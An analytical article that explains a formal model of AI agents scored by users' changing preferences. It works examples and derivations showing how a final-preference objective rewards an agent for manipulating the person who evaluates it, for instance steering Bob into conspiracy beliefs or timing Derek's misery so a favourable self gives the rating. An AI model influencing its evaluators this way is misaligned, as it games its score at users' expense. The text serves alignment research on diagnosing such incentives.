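# Scoring an AI Agent by a Person's Final Preferences: The Incentives When Preferences Can Change

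## The model: a person whose preferences the agent can change

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Their standard methods represent a person's wants by a fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system does, and train the system to get as high a total as it can. But people's wants change, and a system that talks with someone every day, or picks what they read, can be one of the causes. The designer therefore has to choose whether to score the system by the person's preferences when they first switched it on, their preferences at each moment, or their preferences at the end, when they look back over the whole record. Scoring by final preferences means taking the last option. This is appealing because people often understand a thing better afterwards, but it is dangerous because a system that can change the person's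 final preferences can influence its own score.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds a formal model of this problem and opens with the example of a woman called Alice. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she asks it to order fast food. Suppose the assistant was trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It will then disregard her first request and support her fast-food habit, and Alice will end up truly satisfied. The Alice who made the first request might be horrified by this, but the assistant worked as trained and scored very well.

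A good deal of evidence supports the premise that people's preferences change, partly through what they do and what happens to them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review findings from psychology and economics. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. After choosing between two options, people tend to rate the one they chose higher and the one they rejected lower than before, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The wording of a question can also affect preferences. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are the same. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses the same problem in moral judgements given as training feedback. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which a designer should follow, from "illegitimate"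 ones, which a designer might want to ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing why the person changed, which a designer usually doesn't know.

### Decisions over several steps

The usual mathematical model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to that move. For a video recommender, the state could be what the user has watched so far, the action could be recommending the next video, and the reward could be 1 if the user clicks on it and 0 otherwise.

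A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the rewards add up; since the count starts at 0, the last action comes at step $H-1$. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its full record is a trajectory. The best policy is the one with the highest total reward, on average over whatever chance is involved:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

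Because the episode stops after $H$ steps, the right action can depend on how many steps remain. A policy may therefore use the step number $t$ as well as the current state.

### A reward function for each state of mind

There is only one $R$ in that formula. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a whole family. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) is a tuple, an ordered list of ingredients:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

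$S$ and $A$ are the possible states and actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ now gives the probability that the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$ and the person to cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$, given their current states and the agent's action. If different actions lead to different probabilities for $\theta_{t+1}$, the agent can influence what the person will want.

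Each $R_\theta$ covers every possible transition, including those that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. People can have firm views, while sober, about what a friend should do if they get drunk, and people who have changed their minds can have views about how others treated them before. Without this feature, the model could not express retrospective judgement, because the person's final preferences would not cover what happened before those preferences changed.

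The word "preferences" is shorthand for what $\theta$ contains. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever a state-of-the-art reward learning technique would output if applied to the person in that state. Reward learning methods infer a reward function from people's ratings, comparisons or behaviour. Carroll and colleagues point out that, in almost any domain, applying the technique to the same person 80 years apart will produce two different functions.

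This definition has a drawback, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Existing learning techniques don't separate what someone values from what they believe, how they feel or how well they reason. Such a technique may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose, or that a person who gives in and eats the donut preferred it all along. So $\theta$ includes beliefs, moods, hunger and bias as well as values. A person who turns down a second breakfast because they have just eaten one may count as having a new reward function, which Carroll and colleagues find debatable. They let the answer depend on the learning technique, so a change in anything it can separate from values no longer counts as reward change.

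Carroll and colleagues don't model a "true" reward function behind the person's changing preferences because they doubt that one exists. Even if it did, finding it would require either a method that corrects for every human bias or a person in an ideal condition of full information and calm, and they see no realistic way to get either. The resulting model is broad, but nothing in the tuple distinguishes an agent that changes $\theta$ by teaching someone a fact from one that changes it by lying to them.

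### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The running example is the smallest DR-MDP in which the problem appears. Bob uses an AI system that can expose him to conspiracy theories. There is only one external state, so only Bob's mind can change. He starts in a natural state, and in the other state, influenced, he is a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either does nothing or influences him.

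| | Agent does nothing | Agent influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's reward | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's reward | −100 | +100 |
| Bob's cognitive state at the next step | natural | influenced |

In the bottom row, Bob stays as he was before. One act of influence turns natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and one step of inaction turns him back. Real people's preferences change less easily, but a toy model is enough for Carroll and colleagues' purpose, which is to prove that certain failures can exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They chose rewards that a person might plausibly report when asked. For example, a man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists could well say that he doesn't want to be shown conspiracy material, especially if he had already become a conspiracy theorist.

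The two Bobs cannot both have their way. Over $H$ steps natural Bob gives $10H$ to the policy of always doing nothing and would mark down any departure from it. Influenced Bob gives that same policy $-100H$, and gives $100H$ to constant influence. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal by the lights of every reachable cognitive state, where "reachable" means that at least one policy has some chance of bringing it about. In symbols, let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total that policy $\pi$ earns on average when $R_\theta$ scores every step. In an ambiguous DR-MDP, every policy $\pi$ has at least one cognitive state $\theta \in \Theta$ that would prefer some rival policy $\pi'$:

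$$V_\theta(\pi') > V_\theta(\pi)$$

Different reward functions alone do not make a case ambiguous. In another example, one self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the other gives 25 and 20. Both selves rank constant inaction first, so the case is unambiguous.

Most people will side with natural Bob and may suspect that his case is easy, so Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same four rewards. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Energised Diana gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to a nudge, and she wants the nudges even when she is tired and would resent them. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet it is tempting to trust energised Diana and distrust influenced Bob. A general rule that uses only the states, actions, probabilities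 and rewards cannot side with both natural Bob and energised Diana.

One can object that the description must then be incomplete, and that whatever distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's belongs in the rewards or the states. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on such incompleteness. They reply that, in practice, designers will rarely manage to elicit everything that bears on whether an influence was acceptable, so a learning system could easily end up with the same numbers in both cases. That seems right, but then the result is about what a designer can expect to measure, and it leaves open whether a complete enough description would settle the question.

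### Three ways to score the same record

To get a definite best policy from an ambiguous DR-MDP, the designer must choose a utility function $U(\xi)$, which assigns one number to a whole trajectory $\xi$. The trajectory records both the person and the world, listing $s_t$, $\theta_t$, $a_t$, $s_{t+1}$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ at each step. The three objectives most important for what follows all sum a reward over the steps, and they differ only in the subscript on $R$, which identifies the evaluator.

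The real-time objective scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The thought behind it is that the person living through a moment is the one entitled to judge it.

Under the initial-preference objective, the person as they were at the start scores everything:

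$$U_{\mathrm{IR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here the hope is that an agent gains nothing by changing someone's preferences if the changed preferences never count.

The final-preference objective hands the whole record to the person as they are when the episode is over:

$$U_{\mathrm{FR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

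The motive for scoring an agent by a person's final preferences is that people's wants and judgements generally become more refined with time, so hindsight gives the best evaluation available. Carroll and colleagues call this motive and the others "potentially flawed", and the philosophical case for trusting hindsight needs to be examined separately.

A short record shows how much the three scores can differ. The agent influences Bob, does nothing, then influences him again, and Bob is influenced when the episode ends. Carroll and colleagues do not discuss this sequence, but its scores follow from the rewards above.

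| Step | Action | Bob when the agent acts | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | influence | natural | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 1 | nothing | influenced | −100 | +10 | −100 |
| 2 | influence | natural | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| Total | | | −300 | −190 | +100 |

These three steps get the lowest possible real-time score, because at each step the agent did what Bob disliked at the time. But Bob, judging the same three actions by his final preferences, finds them fairly good on balance and dislikes only the pause in the middle.

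The real-time total adds numbers from two different Bobs, which makes sense only if a hundred points means the same to both. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons, even between one person's earlier and later selves. The final-preference objective depends on them too, though this is harder to see because a single Bob scores each record. An agent choosing between a record that ends with natural Bob and one that ends with influenced Bob has to compare totals from both. Suppose influenced Bob reported −5 and +5 instead of −100 and +100. He would rank the two actions exactly as before. But with one step to act, influence would now score 5 from him while inaction would score 10 from natural Bob, so the agent would leave Bob alone. The initial-preference objective avoids this problem as long as every episode starts with the same Bob.

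One could instead include the cognitive state in the ordinary state of an MDP and use a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this leaves open which $\theta$ should be used to evaluate a step on which $\theta$ changes. The most natural reading uses $\theta_t$, which amounts to adopting the real-time objective without arguing for it. They also prove that once the designer has chosen $U(\xi)$, an equivalent ordinary MDP always exists, because one can store the full history in the state and give the entire score as reward on the last step. So the DR-MDP cannot describe any optimal behaviour that a large enough MDP could not. It is useful because its notation includes the evaluator, so a designer has to choose one deliberately.

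### The state after the last action

An episode with $H$ actions has $H+1$ cognitive states, $\theta_0$ to $\theta_H$. The last action happens at step $H-1$, and the final-preference formula uses $\theta_H$, so it scores the agent by the preferences the person has after the agent has finished. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also ends each trajectory with the state that follows the last action, so the convention is not limited to work on changing preferences.

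The choice of final evaluator determines whether the agent's last action can still change who judges. In a one-step episode, suppose the evaluator is $\theta_1$, the Bob who exists after the action. Influencing him earns +100, because influenced Bob does the scoring, and doing nothing earns +10 from natural Bob. If the evaluator were $\theta_0$, the Bob who was there when the agent acted, influence would earn −100 and doing nothing would score higher. In the three-step record above, moving the evaluator back from $\theta_3$ to $\theta_2$ changes the total from +100 to −190. Carroll and colleagues remark that manipulating Bob is optimal under final reward even with a horizon of 1, which is true only if the final evaluator comes after the last action.

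They do not use the same convention throughout. Their measure of influence depends on their definition of how a person's reward function evolves, which lists cognitive states only up to $\theta_{H-1}$. In the one-step case, the list contains only $\theta_0$, which no action can change, so the agent could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and the measure would register no influence. For final-preference scoring, the list has to run to $\theta_H$.

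The right index for a real system depends on when the person gives the verdict. If a user rates a conversation after reading the last reply, that reply may already have affected them, so the rating corresponds to $\theta_H$. For an assistant that produces a single response and then receives a rating, Carroll and colleagues allow either $\theta_0$ or $\theta_1$, depending on how one models the feedback. In Bob's one-step case, influence scores −100 under one choice and +100 under the other.

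## Finding the best policy when the final preferences give the score

Suppose the person judges the agent after its last action, so the evaluator is $\theta_H$. The usual way to find the best policy over a fixed number of steps is backward induction. It finds the best action and its value for every state at the last step, then moves back one step at a time, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and later value. The Bellman equation links each step's value to the next. Under the final-preference objective, this method can't calculate that sum because the immediate reward isn't yet known. It depends on the person's final preferences, which depend on what the agent does later. For example, influencing natural Bob at step 0 earns −100 if he ends the episode natural and +100 if he ends it influenced.

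Carroll and colleagues don't give an algorithm for this objective. They say it is one of the two that may be hardest to optimize, though someone could probably develop suitable Bellman updates. They also doubt that anyone would want to use it, since they consider it more susceptible to influence incentives than any other objective they study. Writing down the updates is still useful because they show where the incentive comes from.

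### Choosing the evaluator along with the record

The easier case is deterministic dynamics, where each action has only one possible result. From a fixed start, a policy then produces a single trajectory, and every trajectory ends in exactly one cognitive state. So one can sort the possible trajectories by their endings. Pick a cognitive state $\theta$ that the person could be in after the last action, score every step by $R_\theta$, and find the highest-scoring trajectory among those that end in $\theta$. Then do the same for every other possible ending and keep the best result:

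$$\max_{\xi} U_{\mathrm{FR}}(\xi) \;=\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta_H}\; \max_{\xi:\,\theta_H = \theta}\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\Theta_H$ contains the cognitive states that some sequence of $H$ actions can leave the person in. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the inner search is ordinary backward induction with one extra rule, which bars trajectories with the wrong ending. Let $W^\theta_t(s, x)$ be the most that evaluator $\theta$ will give to steps $t$ onwards when the world is in state $s$ and the person in cognitive state $x$. Then

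$$W^\theta_H(s, x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = \theta \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad W^\theta_t(s, x) = \max_a \left[ R_\theta(s, a, s') + W^\theta_{t+1}(s', x') \right]$$

where $s'$ and $x'$ are what action $a$ leads to. Without the $-\infty$, the agent could credit itself with praise from an evaluator who never turns up.

Bob can end either influenced or natural. If the agent's last action is influence, he ends influenced. Influenced Bob gives +100 to every act of influence, so the best record with that ending is constant influence, which scores $100H$. If the agent does nothing on the last step, he ends natural, and the best record with that ending is constant inaction, which scores $10H$. Constant influence scores higher at every horizon, including $H = 1$, where the scores are 100 and 10. The same totals hold for Diana and her personal trainer, so the best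 policy there is to nudge her at every step.

The agent therefore chooses both a record and the person who will rate it. If it influences Bob $k$ times in $H$ steps, influenced Bob gives the record $200k - 100H$ and natural Bob gives it $10H - 110k$. The last action determines which Bob rates the record. The agent can get a high score without influencing Bob at every step. Over ten steps, six acts of influence score 200 as long as one of them comes last, which is twice the 100 that natural Bob gives if he is never influenced (counting a point from one Bob as equal to a point from the other).

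The best policy under final preferences sometimes leaves a person's preferences unchanged. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can serve news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a temporary gain but leaves users disillusioned about the quality of what they see, so they give lower ratings. The best policy therefore serves only news. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he rates his situation at −1. An AI system could make him anxious about dehydration until he wants three. He would then drink two, always one short of his target, and rate that at −5, so the best policy leaves him alone. The agent finds these policies by the same search that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though the results here look fine, and it leaves preferences alone because changing them would lower its score.

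In one example from Carroll and colleagues, preferences shift gradually, as habits do. A person and a robot cook together in the video game Overcooked, where each finished dish takes three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The person also cares which job they do. Their liking for delivering onions is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and their liking for delivering plates is $1 - \theta$. Doing a job increases their liking for it, so delivering an onion moves $\theta$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta)$ and delivering a plate moves it to $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta$. Carroll and colleagues say that a robot scored by final reward has an incentive to block the plates, so that a person who began by liking only plates gives in and delivers onions.

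For a single dish, counting only the person's own deliveries, blocking the plates gains the robot 1.625 points. If the person brings the plate and the robot does the rest, $\theta$ stays at 0 and the person's enjoyment adds 1 point. If the person brings the three onions instead, $\theta$ rises to 1/2, 3/4 and then 7/8. Each onion is worth 7/8 by that final taste, so the three add 2.625 points. The gain is small next to the 25 points for the dish, so the robot would not give up a dish for it, but it would block the plates if doing so lost it no other points.

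### When chance decides who evaluates

If influence sometimes fails, the agent cannot select an ending and be sure of getting it. It has to keep track of how every possible evaluator would rate the record so far. Let $g_t^\eta$ be the running total from evaluator $\eta$ before step $t$:

$$g_t^{\eta} = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} R_\eta(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1})$$

Write $\mathbf{g}$ for the whole list of totals, with one entry per possible evaluator, and $\mathbf{r}(s, a, s')$ for the list of ratings that a single step gets from all of them. When the episode ends, the person's cognitive state picks out the total that counts. Before that, the agent chooses whichever action has the best expected value, with the totals carried along:

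$$V_H(s, \theta, \mathbf{g}) = g^{\theta}$$

$$V_t(s, \theta, \mathbf{g}) = \max_a \sum_{s', \theta'} \mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)\; V_{t+1}\big(s', \theta', \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{r}(s, a, s')\big)$$

These are probably the kind of Bellman updates Carroll and colleagues intended, and in any case they find the best policy. All totals start at zero.

Suppose we change Bob's case so that each attempt to influence natural Bob succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves him natural. Once influenced, he stays that way for as long as the agent keeps influencing him. The rewards stay the same. An agent that tries at every step scores $+100H$ if Bob ends up influenced and $-100H$ if every attempt fails, which happens with probability $0.7^H$.

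| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always try to influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −40 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 94.2 |

Working through the updates confirms that no mixed policy beats the better of the two entries in any row. With one step, the best policy leaves Bob alone, because the attempt will probably fail and natural Bob will penalize the agent for it. With two steps, the agent succeeds 51 per cent of the time, but a failure loses as many points as a success gains, so trying averages only 4 points, compared with 20 for leaving Bob alone. With three steps, the agent has enough chances that trying scores higher than leaving Bob alone. Unreliable influence therefore gives Bob some protection in short episodes that he doesn't have when influence always works.

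If the first two attempts fail in the three-step case, natural Bob's total is −200 and influenced Bob's is +200, with one action left. Doing nothing would bring the score to −190. A third attempt has a 30 per cent chance of +300 and a 70 per cent chance of −300, an average of −120, so the agent tries again. If it were starting afresh with one step to go, the same attempt would average −40 against 10 for doing nothing, and the agent would leave Bob alone. The chance of success and Bob's state of mind are the same in both situations, which differ only in what the agent did earlier.

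### Why the past does not cancel

Such behaviour would make no sense in an ordinary MDP, where the reward earned so far adds the same amount to every remaining option and so doesn't affect which is best. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) states the standard result that letting a strategy depend on previous states and actions cannot raise the best achievable value. Under final-preference scoring, the agent's remaining actions can affect the person's final preferences, and therefore how the agent's past is scored.

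The original Bob, on whom influence always works, shows this with three steps. If he is natural before the last action, two different histories could have led to that state.

| First two actions | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total | Score if the agent now does nothing | Score if it now influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| influence, nothing | −90 | 0 | −80 | 100 |
| nothing, nothing | 20 | −200 | 30 | −100 |

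After influence and then a pause (upper row), the agent does best to influence Bob again. Natural Bob already objects to what the agent has done, so the agent makes sure that it is scored by influenced Bob's preferences instead. After two steps of inaction (lower row), the agent does best to leave Bob alone, because natural Bob is content and influenced Bob would object to having been left alone.

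The result depends on the evaluators disagreeing about the past. Suppose the agent had also wrecked Bob's car, and both versions of Bob rated that at −500. Every entry in the table would fall by 500 and neither choice would change, because changing Bob would not make him any less angry about the car. An agent gains from changing a person when it has done something that the person minds now but wouldn't mind after the change. This covers most of what people mean by getting someone to come round to something after the fact.

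Let $D$ be natural Bob's total minus influenced Bob's. With $m$ steps left, the best the agent can do with natural Bob as evaluator is to leave him alone from then on, which adds $10m$. The best it can do with influenced Bob is to influence him from then on, which adds $100m$. So influence is the better choice whenever

$$D < 90m$$

Each step of inaction raises $D$ by 110 and each act of influence lowers it by 200. An agent that has done nothing for the first $n$ steps will therefore start influencing Bob if $110n < 90(H - n)$, that is, if $n$ is less than 45 per cent of $H$. In an episode of 100 steps, 44 initial steps of inaction don't protect Bob, but 46 do. A good record therefore weakens the agent's incentive to change the person, while a mistake the person resents strengthens it.

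This example is limited because an agent that follows the best policy from the start influences Bob at every step, so it never reaches either history in the table. When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, a list of actions written in advance can do as well as any policy. The history matters if someone else chose the actions for a while, or if chance affected what happened.

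Suppose a fault disables the agent's controls for the first two steps and produces one of the two histories in the table, with equal probability. (In the formal model, the fault is a random change in the external state, which is back to normal by the last step.) Either way, the agent then faces natural Bob with one step left. If it can't remember which history occurred, it has to treat both alike, so influencing Bob gives an average score of 0 and doing nothing gives −25. If it can remember, it influences Bob after the first history and leaves him alone after the second, which gives an average of 65.

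Carroll and colleagues write in an appendix that optimal policies over a fixed horizon have the form $\pi(s, \theta, t)$, so they depend only on the external state, the person's cognitive state and the step number. This is true for the real-time objective, but it can fail for the final-preference objective unless $s$ already summarizes the past, as the comparison of 65 with 0 shows. They come close to saying this elsewhere, when they note that turning a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP may require putting the history in the state.

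### What the state has to remember

This also gives a sharper answer to the suggestion that one could include $\theta$ in the state and use a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues objected that this leaves the choice of evaluator open, and that rating each step by $\theta_t$ amounts to the real-time objective. Rating each step by $\theta_{t+1}$ gives yet another objective. Each act of influence would earn +100 from the Bob it creates, and each step of doing nothing would earn +10 from the Bob it restores. The sequence influence, nothing, influence would therefore score 210, whereas influenced Bob gives the whole sequence 100 when he looks back on it.

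No reward of this kind can reproduce the final-preference score. In the table above, switching the last action from nothing to influence raises the score by 180 after one history and lowers it by 130 after the other, although the external state, Bob's cognitive state and the step number are the same in both rows. A reward that depends only on those, the action and its immediate result would have to change the score by the same amount both times. For the final-preference objective, the state must therefore include some memory of what the agent did, as well as $\theta$, because the last $\theta$ selects the evaluator.

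Theorem 2, Carroll and colleagues' result that an equivalent ordinary MDP always exists, provides that memory in the bluntest way available. The state at step $t$ becomes the entire history up to then:

$$\dot{s}_t = (s_0, \theta_0, a_0, s_1, \theta_1, a_1, \dots, s_t, \theta_t)$$

The proof as written assigns the whole score based on the last state and action, before the person's preferences change for the final time. Applying it to the final-preference objective requires assigning the score only once $\theta_H$ is known, a small change that leaves the argument valid.

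Researchers outside AI alignment have long studied decision processes in which the reward depends on everything that has happened so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with introducing them in 1996. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), a policy for such a process maps the whole sequence of past states to an action. Planners usually avoid storing the whole sequence, though. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) uses "expanded states", which add enough information to the ordinary state that the reward depends only on the current expanded state.

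For the final-preference objective, the list of running totals can replace the full history, and there can be far fewer possible lists than histories. Before the last action of a 20-step episode with Bob, there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible histories. The totals depend only on how many times the agent has influenced him, so there are 38 combinations of totals and cognitive state. The number is this small because Bob's rewards take so few values. In a richer environment where every step had its own irregular reward, almost every history could have its own list of totals, and the reduction would disappear.

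An agent can score just as well using only the current state and the list of running totals as it can using the full history. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the corresponding result for a single running total of reward, in work on agents that weigh gains, losses and probabilities as people tend to. The proof takes any policy that uses the full history and constructs a second policy that sees only the state and the total. For each combination of state and total, the second policy takes each action as often as the first does. Both policies therefore reach every combination with the same probability. The argument carries over to a list of totals because the list also changes by a fixed rule at each step and the final score depends only on the list and $\theta_H$.

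The list can be shortened slightly further. Adding the same number to every total changes every option's value by that number, so the agent only needs the differences between totals. With two evaluators, that is the single number $D$. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) poses the general form of this problem for preferences over consumption that depend on the past. The problem is to find the coarsest addition to the physical state that still allows evaluation step by step. Carroll and colleagues leave the matching problem for DR-MDPs to future work, apart from noting that the real-time objective needs only the current $\theta$.

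### The Writer's Curse

With Bob, the self who gives the best final score is also the self who exists while the agent does what that self likes. Carroll and colleagues give an example where these are different selves, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit and call the Writer's Curse. In it, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it.

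When Derek's final preferences give the score, the best policy is to push him into poetry at every step except the last. When the pushing stops at the last step, he gives up poetry and goes back to longing to write. He then judges the whole episode by that preference, and he is delighted to have spent nearly all of it as a poet.

Carroll and colleagues have the unhappy poet rate his life at −10 a step. For illustration, suppose that ambitious Derek would rate each step spent as a poet at +10, and that the unhappy poet and ambitious Derek would both rate a step of ordinary life at 0. The episode has five steps, numbered 0 to 4, and each is rated on Derek's way of life when it starts. He begins in ordinary life, so if the assistant encourages him at steps 0 to 3, he is a poet at steps 1 to 4.

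| Assistant's actions at steps 0 to 4 | Derek at the end | Final-preference score |
|---|---|---|
| encourage four times, then stop | ambitious | +40 |
| encourage five times | unhappy | −40 |
| do nothing until the last step, then encourage | unhappy | 0 |
| do nothing throughout | ambitious | 0 |

For the ambitious evaluator, the best record has as much poetry as possible, followed by a stop in time for him to return. For the unhappy evaluator, the best record is in the third row, where the assistant pushes Derek into poetry too late for any of it to count. The search picks the top row. Derek rates his life at −10 in each of four steps, and the record then gets +40 from the ambitious preferences he ends with, which he didn't have during those steps.

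Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as undesirable but allow that readers may disagree. One could defend it because Derek did want to be a poet, knowing that it might make him miserable, and some people would call a hard life of writing worth it. But the timing of the last step is hard to defend on those grounds. The assistant stops because the rating is due, not because poetry has served its purpose or Derek has had enough. This influence also differs from what happened to Bob. Derek has the same preferences when he gives the verdict as he had at the start, so a check that compared only his first and last cognitive states would show no change.

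### Episodes that end and agents that replan

The trick with the last step works only if there is a last step. Carroll and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "horizon". It can be the length of the episode, which is how this analysis has used $H$ so far, or it can be a planning depth. At each step, an agent that replans treats the current state and the person's current preferences as the start of a new episode of $H$ steps, works out the best plan for that episode, and takes only the first action before planning again.

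They illustrate the difference with a choice between staying and going, in which preferences play no part. Staying earns 1 at every step. Going earns more than 1 once, but the average reward after that is zero. In an episode of fixed length, the best policy is to stay until the final step and then go. An agent that replans with a depth of 1 goes immediately. With any greater depth, it plans at every step to stay now and go later, so it never goes.

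Derek's assistant behaves the same way. If it replans with a depth of 2 or more, the best plan is always to encourage Derek now and stop at the end of the plan. Each replanning moves that end later, so the assistant encourages him forever. His life becomes nothing but poetry, and the ambitious Derek who would approve never returns. With a depth of exactly 1, the first step of the plan is also the last, so the assistant leaves Derek alone and his life has no poetry.

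Carroll and colleagues find that a replanning agent also influences Bob, and does so at every depth, as expected from the totals of $100H$ and $10H$. Replanning removes the protection that earlier harmless steps gave him, because the agent resets all the running totals to zero at each step. In the fixed episode, after two harmless steps with one to go, the agent did not influence natural Bob, because influenced Bob would have resented the two steps of inaction. An agent replanning with a depth of 1 does not count those steps, so it compares 100 with 10 and influences him.

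The appropriate reading depends on the system. A conversation that ends with a rating is an episode with a real last step, so something like the trick played on Derek is at least possible there. An assistant that someone keeps for years and that plans a little way ahead each time is closer to a replanning agent. "Final preferences" is a strange name for what determines such an assistant's score, because the evaluator at each moment is the person as they would be at the end of a plan that the assistant will not carry out. If someone asked Derek for a verdict along the way, he would answer as the unhappy poet, who gives −10 for every step he has spent writing.

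## Testing whether a score rewards changing the evaluator

For Bob and Derek, a designer can work out the best policy and see how it affects them. Larger systems need a general test of whether a score gives the agent a reason to change the person scoring it. Several formal tests exist, but they don't always agree. An agent may change someone without gaining from it, and its score may depend on who evaluates it even when it leaves that person alone.

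### The person with and without the agent

The simplest test compares how the person's preferences develop under the best policy with how they would develop if the agent did nothing. Carroll and colleagues call the latter the natural reward evolution. It is the probability distribution that the inaction policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}$, gives over sequences of cognitive states $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_H)$. Running the sequence to $\theta_H$ rather than $\theta_{H-1}$ makes sure that influence at the last step counts. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it gives a different distribution:

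$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\mathrm{noop}})$$

A score creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. Final-preference scoring creates this incentive in Bob's case at every horizon, because inaction keeps him natural while the best policy makes him a conspiracy theorist from the first step on. It also creates one in Derek's case, where inaction leaves him ambitious throughout but the best policy makes him an unhappy poet for a while.

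The word "every" makes the definition strict. If two policies tie for the best score and only one changes the person, there is no influence incentive, although training could produce either policy. But the definition is also very broad, because any difference between the distributions counts, whatever its size or cause. A tutor that teaches a child to like fractions influences the child in the same sense as the system that converts Bob. So a positive result is a reason to look more closely, and a negative result is reassuring only if the analyst has also checked for ties.

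Carroll and colleagues offer a rough working definition for identifying where an agent is steering a person. There is an incentive for influence toward a particular $\theta$ if $\theta$ is the person's most likely final cognitive state under any optimal policy but not under inaction. This definition works for Bob, but there is no such incentive under it in Derek's case, because he ends up ambitious under both an optimal policy and inaction.

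The definition can also miss a change that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose again that each attempt to influence Bob works with probability 0.3, and that influenced Bob now rates an act of influence at +400 instead of +100. In a one-step episode, trying averages $0.3 \times 400 - 0.7 \times 100 = 50$ points, against 10 for doing nothing, so the best policy is to try. Natural Bob is still the more likely result, so the definition doesn't count this as influence toward either state, even though Bob's chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist has risen from zero to 30 per cent.

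Both definitions need an account of inaction, which is hard to give for a recommender because it has to show something. In the news and clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take serving news as the baseline because a recommender driven by upvotes would probably do that by default, though they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The choice determines whether the best policy under final preferences counts as influencing users. That policy serves only news, so it has no influence if news is the baseline. If the baseline were clickbait, which leaves users disillusioned, the same policy would count as influencing them because it spares them the disillusionment.

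If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the episode starts, inaction turns him back into natural Bob, so an agent that keeps him as he is counts as influencing him. That makes sense if he holds those beliefs only because the agent keeps reinforcing them. But it means that "natural" refers to how a person would develop without the agent from now on, so a lack of change doesn't show that the agent had no influence.

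Carroll and colleagues think the baseline is still useful for theory, and say that difficulty in defining it for a given system is a reason for caution. Estimating it would also take a lot of data. They sketch a procedure that groups people by cognitive state, learns one reward function for each group, and uses records of past interactions to estimate how people move between states. The procedure assumes that people in the same state judge and change alike. It also assumes that the analyst can observe each person's state, which is hard to do when the state includes beliefs, moods and biases.

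### Whether the change itself pays

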